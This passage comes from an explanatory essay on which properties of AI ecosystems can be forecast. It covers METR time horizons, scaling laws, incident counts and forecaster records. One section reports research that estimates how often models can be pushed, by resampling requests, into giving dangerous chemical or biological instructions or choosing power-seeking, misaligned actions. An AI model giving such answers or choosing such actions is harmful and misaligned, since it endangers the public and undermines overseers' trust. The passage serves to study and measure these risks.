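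Attention on Moltbook was unequal, as in the song markets. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) reports that the top 10% of agents received nearly half of all interactions. But Li and colleagues found that the most influential agents changed from day to day. This much inequality would not by itself make averages unstable. If the top 1,000 of 10,000 independent agents shared half of the attention equally, and the rest shared the other half equally, an average weighted by attention would be as steady as an average over 3,600 equally weighted agents. A correlation of 0.05 between agents would reduce that 3,600 to about 20.

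### How many runs are enough?

Most of these experiments used 12 to 40 runs per condition. That is enough to detect large differences in an average but not to estimate the probability of rare events. The table assumes independent runs.

| Runs | Margin of error for an outcome seen in half of them | Possible probability of an outcome never seen |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | ±28 percentage points | up to 22% |
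| 20 | ±22 | up to 14% |
| 30 | ±18 | up to 10% |
| 40 | ±15 | up to 7% |

A team that behaved safely in all 30 runs could therefore still fail about once in every ten.

Runs can also be correlated with one another. Ezaki and colleagues collected data more than once for a condition in which Luna agents had not seen the record of the server's recovery. These agents chose server A in 27% of an early set of 108 decisions and 52% of a later set of 216. The difference is more than four times what chance would normally produce if all the decisions were independent, so something other than sampling error probably changed between the sessions. Repeating an experiment hundreds of times on the same day cannot reveal or average out such a change. The relevant sample size is then the number of separate sessions, which is small in most of these studies.

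## Which properties of AI ecosystems can be forecast as models and users change

The physics of the atmosphere will be the same in 2050 as it is today, but within a year an AI ecosystem may run mostly on new models, and its users will have found new tasks for them. Statistics measured this year will describe next year's system only if they carry over from one model to the next. The easiest case to forecast is a single model that stays the same while its number of users grows.

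### Rare behaviour in one model

Developers may test a model on a few thousand requests before release, but its users can send billions a day. If none of 1,000 independent test requests produces a harmful answer, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 harmful answers per million requests.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from each test request. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a request that a model refuses once may succeed on the thousandth attempt. The *elicitation probability* p of a request is the probability that a single answer to it shows the behaviour being tested. Researchers can estimate p by repeating the request many times. If the behaviour is one specific answer, they can calculate p directly from the model.

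Most of the danger comes from the few requests with the highest p. To estimate how high p will get in a larger set of requests, Jones and colleagues use the statistics of extremes, as researchers do for once-in-a-century storms. They convert each p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which has no upper limit. They then assume that the share of requests scoring above ψ falls exponentially at high scores, which is the case ξ = 0 in the formula for maxima. They fit this exponential to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. If p(n) is the level that only one request in n exceeds, the result is

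−ln p(n) = c n^(−k),

where the fit gives the constants c and k. In the illustration below, the first two rows are test results and the rest are forecasts.

| Requests | −log₁₀ p(n) | p(n) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 6.5% |

A tester who sends each of the 1,000 requests once will probably see no harmful answer. But 100,000 requests are likely to include one that has about a 1.7% chance of producing a harmful answer each time it is sent, and someone who sends that request 100 times has an 81% chance of getting at least one.

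Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts using sets of 100 to 1,000 requests and compared them with results for much larger sets. They also tested whether different background instructions led a model to choose power-seeking or similar actions in multiple-choice questions. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of 10. The simpler method fits a bell curve to all the scores, not just the highest.

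| Quantity forecast | Extreme-value method | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest p for a specific harmful answer | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of requests with p above a set level | 0.76–0.84 | 3.3–4.0 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 tests | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of background instructions that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.1 |

An average error of 1.7 is a factor of 50, but 72% of those forecasts were within a factor of 10, so a minority of very bad forecasts must account for much of the average. The extreme-value method underestimated the highest p in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method. The extreme-value method was more accurate in a smaller experiment that counted any answer containing key information. Its average error there was 0.17, and in 75% of cases it correctly forecast whether the highest p would exceed one half.

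This is accurate enough to show that a behaviour nobody saw in testing will probably appear in use, but usually not how often. The largest deployments in the study were at most about 1,000 times the size of the test, and their requests came from the same source as the test requests. But real users find new uses for a model, and attackers change their requests when the old ones fail. A new model also needs a new forecast, which developers can make by repeating the test for each release.

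### Training loss and performance on tasks

Some properties follow a pattern across many models. The best-known is *training loss*, which measures how badly a language model predicts the next word or word fragment in a text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted the formula

L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28,

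where N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of words and word fragments in its training data. For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion words or fragments, the loss is 1.94. Making both ten times larger takes about 100 times as much computation and lowers the loss to 1.81.

A formula like this is a *scaling law*. It gives a prediction of the second kind, because it estimates how more computation would change the loss but not when anyone will use that much. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computation.

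However, a smooth fall in loss can produce sudden changes in what a model can do, which is what people care about. If a task requires ten correct steps in a row, raising the success rate per step from 70% to 90% raises success on the whole task from 3% to 35%. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie and colleagues found that performance on particular tasks followed a simple scaling law in only 39% of the cases they examined. Trends can also reverse. Larger models had been doing worse on a test of whether models judge a bet by its odds or by its outcome, but GPT-4 answered almost perfectly.

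Scaling laws for training loss also describe only the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now add extensive reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) credits this method with gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

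### The length of tasks that AI can finish

The most widely cited trend in AI capabilities comes from METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its researchers estimate how long each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, takes a human expert. They then fit a curve to each AI model's results:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

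Here t is the time a person takes to do a task, and β sets how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The *time horizon* h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. It measures task difficulty, not how long the AI works. GPT-4, released in 2023, had a time horizon of about 4 minutes.

The horizon has grown roughly exponentially, but the growth rate depends on which years the trend includes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the doubling times below. The last column applies each one to Claude Opus 4.5, a November 2025 model with an estimated horizon of 5.3 hours.

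| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Predicted horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 19 hours |
| 2023 onwards | 131 days | 6.9 times | 37 hours |
| 2024 onwards | 89 days | 17 times | about 90 hours |

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's trend in November 2026 with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. The forecast from the trend since 2023 was therefore about right. This was partly luck, because the 95% range for Opus 4.5 ran from 2.8 to 12.2 hours, which would have given a forecast of anywhere from 20 to 84 hours.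 Most of the human times for the new tasks were also estimated rather than measured.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the time horizon at the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. A month later, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5 to 66. Cotra then raised the forecast to over 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). If the horizon was about 40 hours in November, the January median was too low and the revised forecast will probably be too high, since even another doubling by the end of the year would give only 80.

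Older trends have mostly underestimated progress. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) fitted a trend to models released before late February 2025 and compared it with eight later models. All eight had longer horizons than predicted, typically by a factor of 3.6. Random errors would have fallen on both sides of the trend, so the most likely explanation is that growth had accelerated. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many tests into one scale, also found that its method would have underestimated the previous year's progress.

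Forecasts of acceleration can also be wrong. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had seen good arguments that horizons might reach 8 hours by August 2025, but GPT-5, released that month, reached little more than 2 hours. At that point, the doubling time for 2025 was about 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024 (ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*).

The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than any one model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%, while individual horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3. This check didn't cover the choice of tasks, which matters more. When METR replaced and added tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131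 days, although the two sets of models largely overlapped.

Forecasters also cannot tell from the trend when it will end. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) disputes METR's conclusion that growth is exponential, even though an exponential explains 98% of the variance in METR's original data. Growth that will eventually level off looks exponential at first. METR replies that it has seen no slowdown, and that early data are almost useless for estimating where such a curve would level off.

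### From test results to real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and mostly have answers that a computer can check, unlike much ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google published on how their own staff use AI. In the companies' data, the task length at which AI succeeds 80% of the time was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The estimates from METR's trend were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

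Part of that gap may come from the comparison itself, because Naam had to convert scores from another index into time horizons, and employees may give AI tasks that nobody could complete. But METR's own tests also suggest a gap. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. The best model reached "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. METR has too few such tasks to estimate a trend.

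Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives a broader test of forecasts. It compares the median forecasts of 421 people surveyed at the start of 2025 with the outcomes. The last column, calculated from its figures, is the forecast's error divided by the error from assuming no change (persistence). Values below 1 mean that the forecast had skill relative to persistence.

| Quantity | At the start | Forecast | Outcome | Error relative to persistence |
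|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.02 |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.06 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.26 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.27 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.43 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 0.56 |
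| Americans who name technology as the top US problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 7.9 |

The forecasts of test scores were good, although a new OpenAI model, o3, raised two of the starting scores during the survey. Using o3's score as the starting point raises the relative error for SWE-Bench Verified to 0.77. The forecasters did worse on society's response to AI, and they would have done far better on public concern by predicting no change.

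The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings. The forecasters put the chance at 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and all three ratings rose. Their Brier score of 0.26 is slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time, but three outcomes are far too few to judge their skill.

Other forecasting records are just as mixed. In forecasts that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned from 2021 to 2023, AI experts and experienced forecasters both underestimated progress on tests such as MATH (*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026)). By contrast, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in *AI 2027*, the project's scenario for rapid AI development,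 although OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the scenario's figure. The annual State of AI Report counts 33 of its 69 one-year forecasts as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong.

### Counting incidents

A forecaster interested in harm might try to predict the number of AI incidents. The AI Incident Database, a public collection opened in 2020, records events in which an AI system allegedly caused or nearly caused harm. Most entries come from news reports, and a single entry can cover one victim or thousands. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find incidents in the news.

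The number of recorded incidents is a product of three things:

recorded incidents = uses of AI × harm per use × share of harm that someone records.

If use doubles, harm per use falls by 30% and the share of harms that are recorded rises by half, the number of recorded harms rises by a factor of 2 × 0.7 × 1.5, or 2.1. Someone who saw only that number could conclude that AI had become more dangerous, even though the average use had become safer.

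Counts for past years also change. Stanford University's AI Index, which uses the AI Incident Database, reported 123 incidents for 2023 in its 2024 edition. A year later it reported 233 for 2024, a rise of 56%, which implies about 149 for 2023, probably because editors had since added older cases. Using the original count of 123 would have given a rise of 89%.

Tornado records have a similar problem. The number of tornadoes reported in the United States each year more than doubled between the 1950s and the 2000s, mainly because observers and radar found more of the weak ones. Strong tornadoes, which people rarely missed, showed no such rise. A count of severe AI incidents that are hard to overlook would probably be more reliable than a count of all incidents, but it would include fewer events.

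Mandatory reporting reduces the dependence on news coverage but creates other breaks in the record. Since 2021, the US road safety agency has required companies to report certain crashes of self-driving and partly automated vehicles. The agency warns that the counts aren't adjusted for distance driven, and that cars which automatically send crash data to their makers produce more reports. It narrowed the reporting rules in 2025, so a lower count since then may not mean fewer crashes. The European Union's AI Act will require companies to report serious incidents with high-risk systems, including deaths and major damage to property. Reports will probably rise sharply in the first years under such a rule, whatever happens to the underlying rate of incidents.

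Chance alone would make a yearly count of 233 vary by only about 15, or 7%. Chance accounts for most of the year-to-year variation in Atlantic hurricane counts, but changes in use and reporting affect AI incident counts much more than chance does. Forecasting next year's incident count therefore mostly means forecasting use and reporting.

### Next year's incidents and a market with one model

A forecast of next year's incident rate is a prediction of the first kind. It depends on current usage trends, which models developers release and how quickly they fix faults. A forecast of how the rate would change if most agents ran on one model is a prediction of the second kind.

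Suppose each model has a 5% chance per year of a hidden flaw that makes every agent running on it fail. With 20 equally popular models and independent flaws, an average of 5% of agents fail each year, and the chance that more than half fail in a given year is less than one in a billion. If all agents run on one model, the average is still 5%, but there is a 5% chance each year that they all fail.

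Real models fall between these cases, because different models often make the same mistakes. The 5% might also change. A developer with the whole market could spend more on finding flaws, but attackers would also gain more from finding one.

Predictions of the first kind have a longer public record than those of the second, but that record consists mostly of test scores, not measurements of harm. Researchers have tested some predictions of the second kind for single models, such as how the loss changes with more computation or how the highest elicitation probability changes with more requests. For groups of agents, they have run small experiments that change the model, the team or the shared information. None of these tests shows how a whole market would respond if one model became dominant.

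### Where the comparison with climate is weakest

AI ecosystems have no conserved quantity like energy, and nothing returns the incident rate to a fixed level the way heat loss steadies global temperature. The supply of chips and electricity, and the time it takes to build data centres, limit how much AI people can run, but these limits do little to help predict how many uses will cause harm. Developers also fix faults after incidents, which works like a negative feedback, but its strength depends on budgets, laws and public attention, so forecasters have much less reason to trust it than the physics of heat loss.

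Models also change faster than incident records accumulate. Claude Opus 4.6 appeared two and a half months after Opus 4.5. If a model stays in use for six months and causes one serious incident a month, the six incidents are enough to estimate its incident rate only to within about 40%. Estimating the rate to within 10% would take about 100 incidents, or about eight years.

A population can keep stable statistics while its members change. Life insurers can predict how many customers will die next year even though they insure different people from those of 50 years ago. METR's trend works the same way across generations of models. But life insurers rely on death rates that change slowly, whereas AI may be speeding up its own development. METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3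 times, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). If that is right, the growth rate is changing, and forecasts based on the trend from past models will keep being too low.

Weather forecasters can also learn from decades of measurements reprocessed with one consistent method. AI researchers have no comparable archive. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) found that records rarely link a model's abilities to the resources used to build it, that new versions of tests don't always use the same scale as the old ones, and that many results come from a few sources. When METR changed its tasks in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, partly because some were no longer available.

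Much of the best evidence is private. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its assessment, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers advance faster.

A developer who has kept an old AI model can run it again on new tests or in different groups of models, whereas meteorologists cannot rerun the actual summer of 2003 with a different ocean. A shared archive of old models and records of their use would therefore be more useful than a weather archive covering the same number of years, although it would still lack the users and the internet of the time.

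### Forecasts that change the outcome

Unlike the weather, people can change their behavior in response to a forecast. The economist Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976) that relationships measured under one policy may fail under another, because people adjust their decisions to the new policy. The same problem arises when forecasting the effects of a dominant model. Incident rates from a market with many models reflect how much effort attackers now put into each one. If nearly every agent ran on one model, attackers would have reason to concentrate on it, and the old rates would no longer apply.

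In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Juan Perdomo and colleagues studied forecasts that change the outcomes they predict. They call a forecast *performatively stable* if it is the best one for the outcomes that occur once people have reacted to it. They proved that repeatedly updating a forecast on new data leads to a stable one if people react weakly enough and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions.

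Suppose that 100 incidents would occur if nobody expected any, and that each predicted incident leads to precautions that prevent half an incident. A forecast of f then produces

100 − 0.5f

incidents. Someone who always predicts last year's number, starting from 100, will see 50, then 75, then 62.5, and will gradually approach 66.7. At that value, the forecast and the outcome agree. If each predicted incident instead prevented 1.2, a forecast of 100 would produce no incidents, a forecast of zero would produce 100, and the numbers would alternate forever. A correct forecast of 45.5 still exists, but a forecaster who only copies last year's number will never reach it.

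Developers' reactions to forecasts also make the forecasts harder to judge. If Jones and colleagues' method leads a developer to fix a dangerous behaviour before release, the predicted harm never occurs and the forecast looks like a false alarm. By contrast, attention to a test can raise scores, because developers train their models to do well on it. Some forecasters in Epoch AI's survey gave this as a reason to expect rapid progress on SWE-Bench Verified.

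Climate projections may influence emissions, so climate scientists publish the warming expected under several emissions scenarios rather than predict which one people will choose. AI forecasters could likewise estimate incident rates with and without a particular safeguard. This works best when researchers can test the safeguard in an experiment, and less well against attackers, who will look for ways around it.

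### The candidates compared

The horizons in the table are judgements. For task length, for example, the horizon is one year because past trends have stayed within a factor of two to four for about that long.

| Property | Slow driver | Likely horizon | Available record | Main way of failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare behaviour in one model | number and type of requests | until the model or its users change, often a few months | extrapolations of up to about 1,000 times in simulated use | attackers adapt, or requests differ from those in the test |
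| Training loss | computation and data | no fixed date; up to about 10,000 times more computation | families of models since 2020 | developers change the training method or data |
| Length of checkable tasks | computation and research effort | about one year, to within a factor of two to four | models since 2019, with changes in the tasks | the growth rate changes, or the tests become too easy |
| Success at a particular job | the same, plus how well its results can be checked | a few months | short and mostly private | progress comes in jumps, or good test results don't carry over to real work |
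| Recorded incidents | amount of use and reporting rules | about one year, very roughly | public databases since 2020, mostly from news reports | a change in reporting looks like a change in harm |
| Effect of most agents running on one model | market shares | no fixed date; direction only | small experiments with groups of agents | an unknown shared flaw, or attackers who concentrate on that model |
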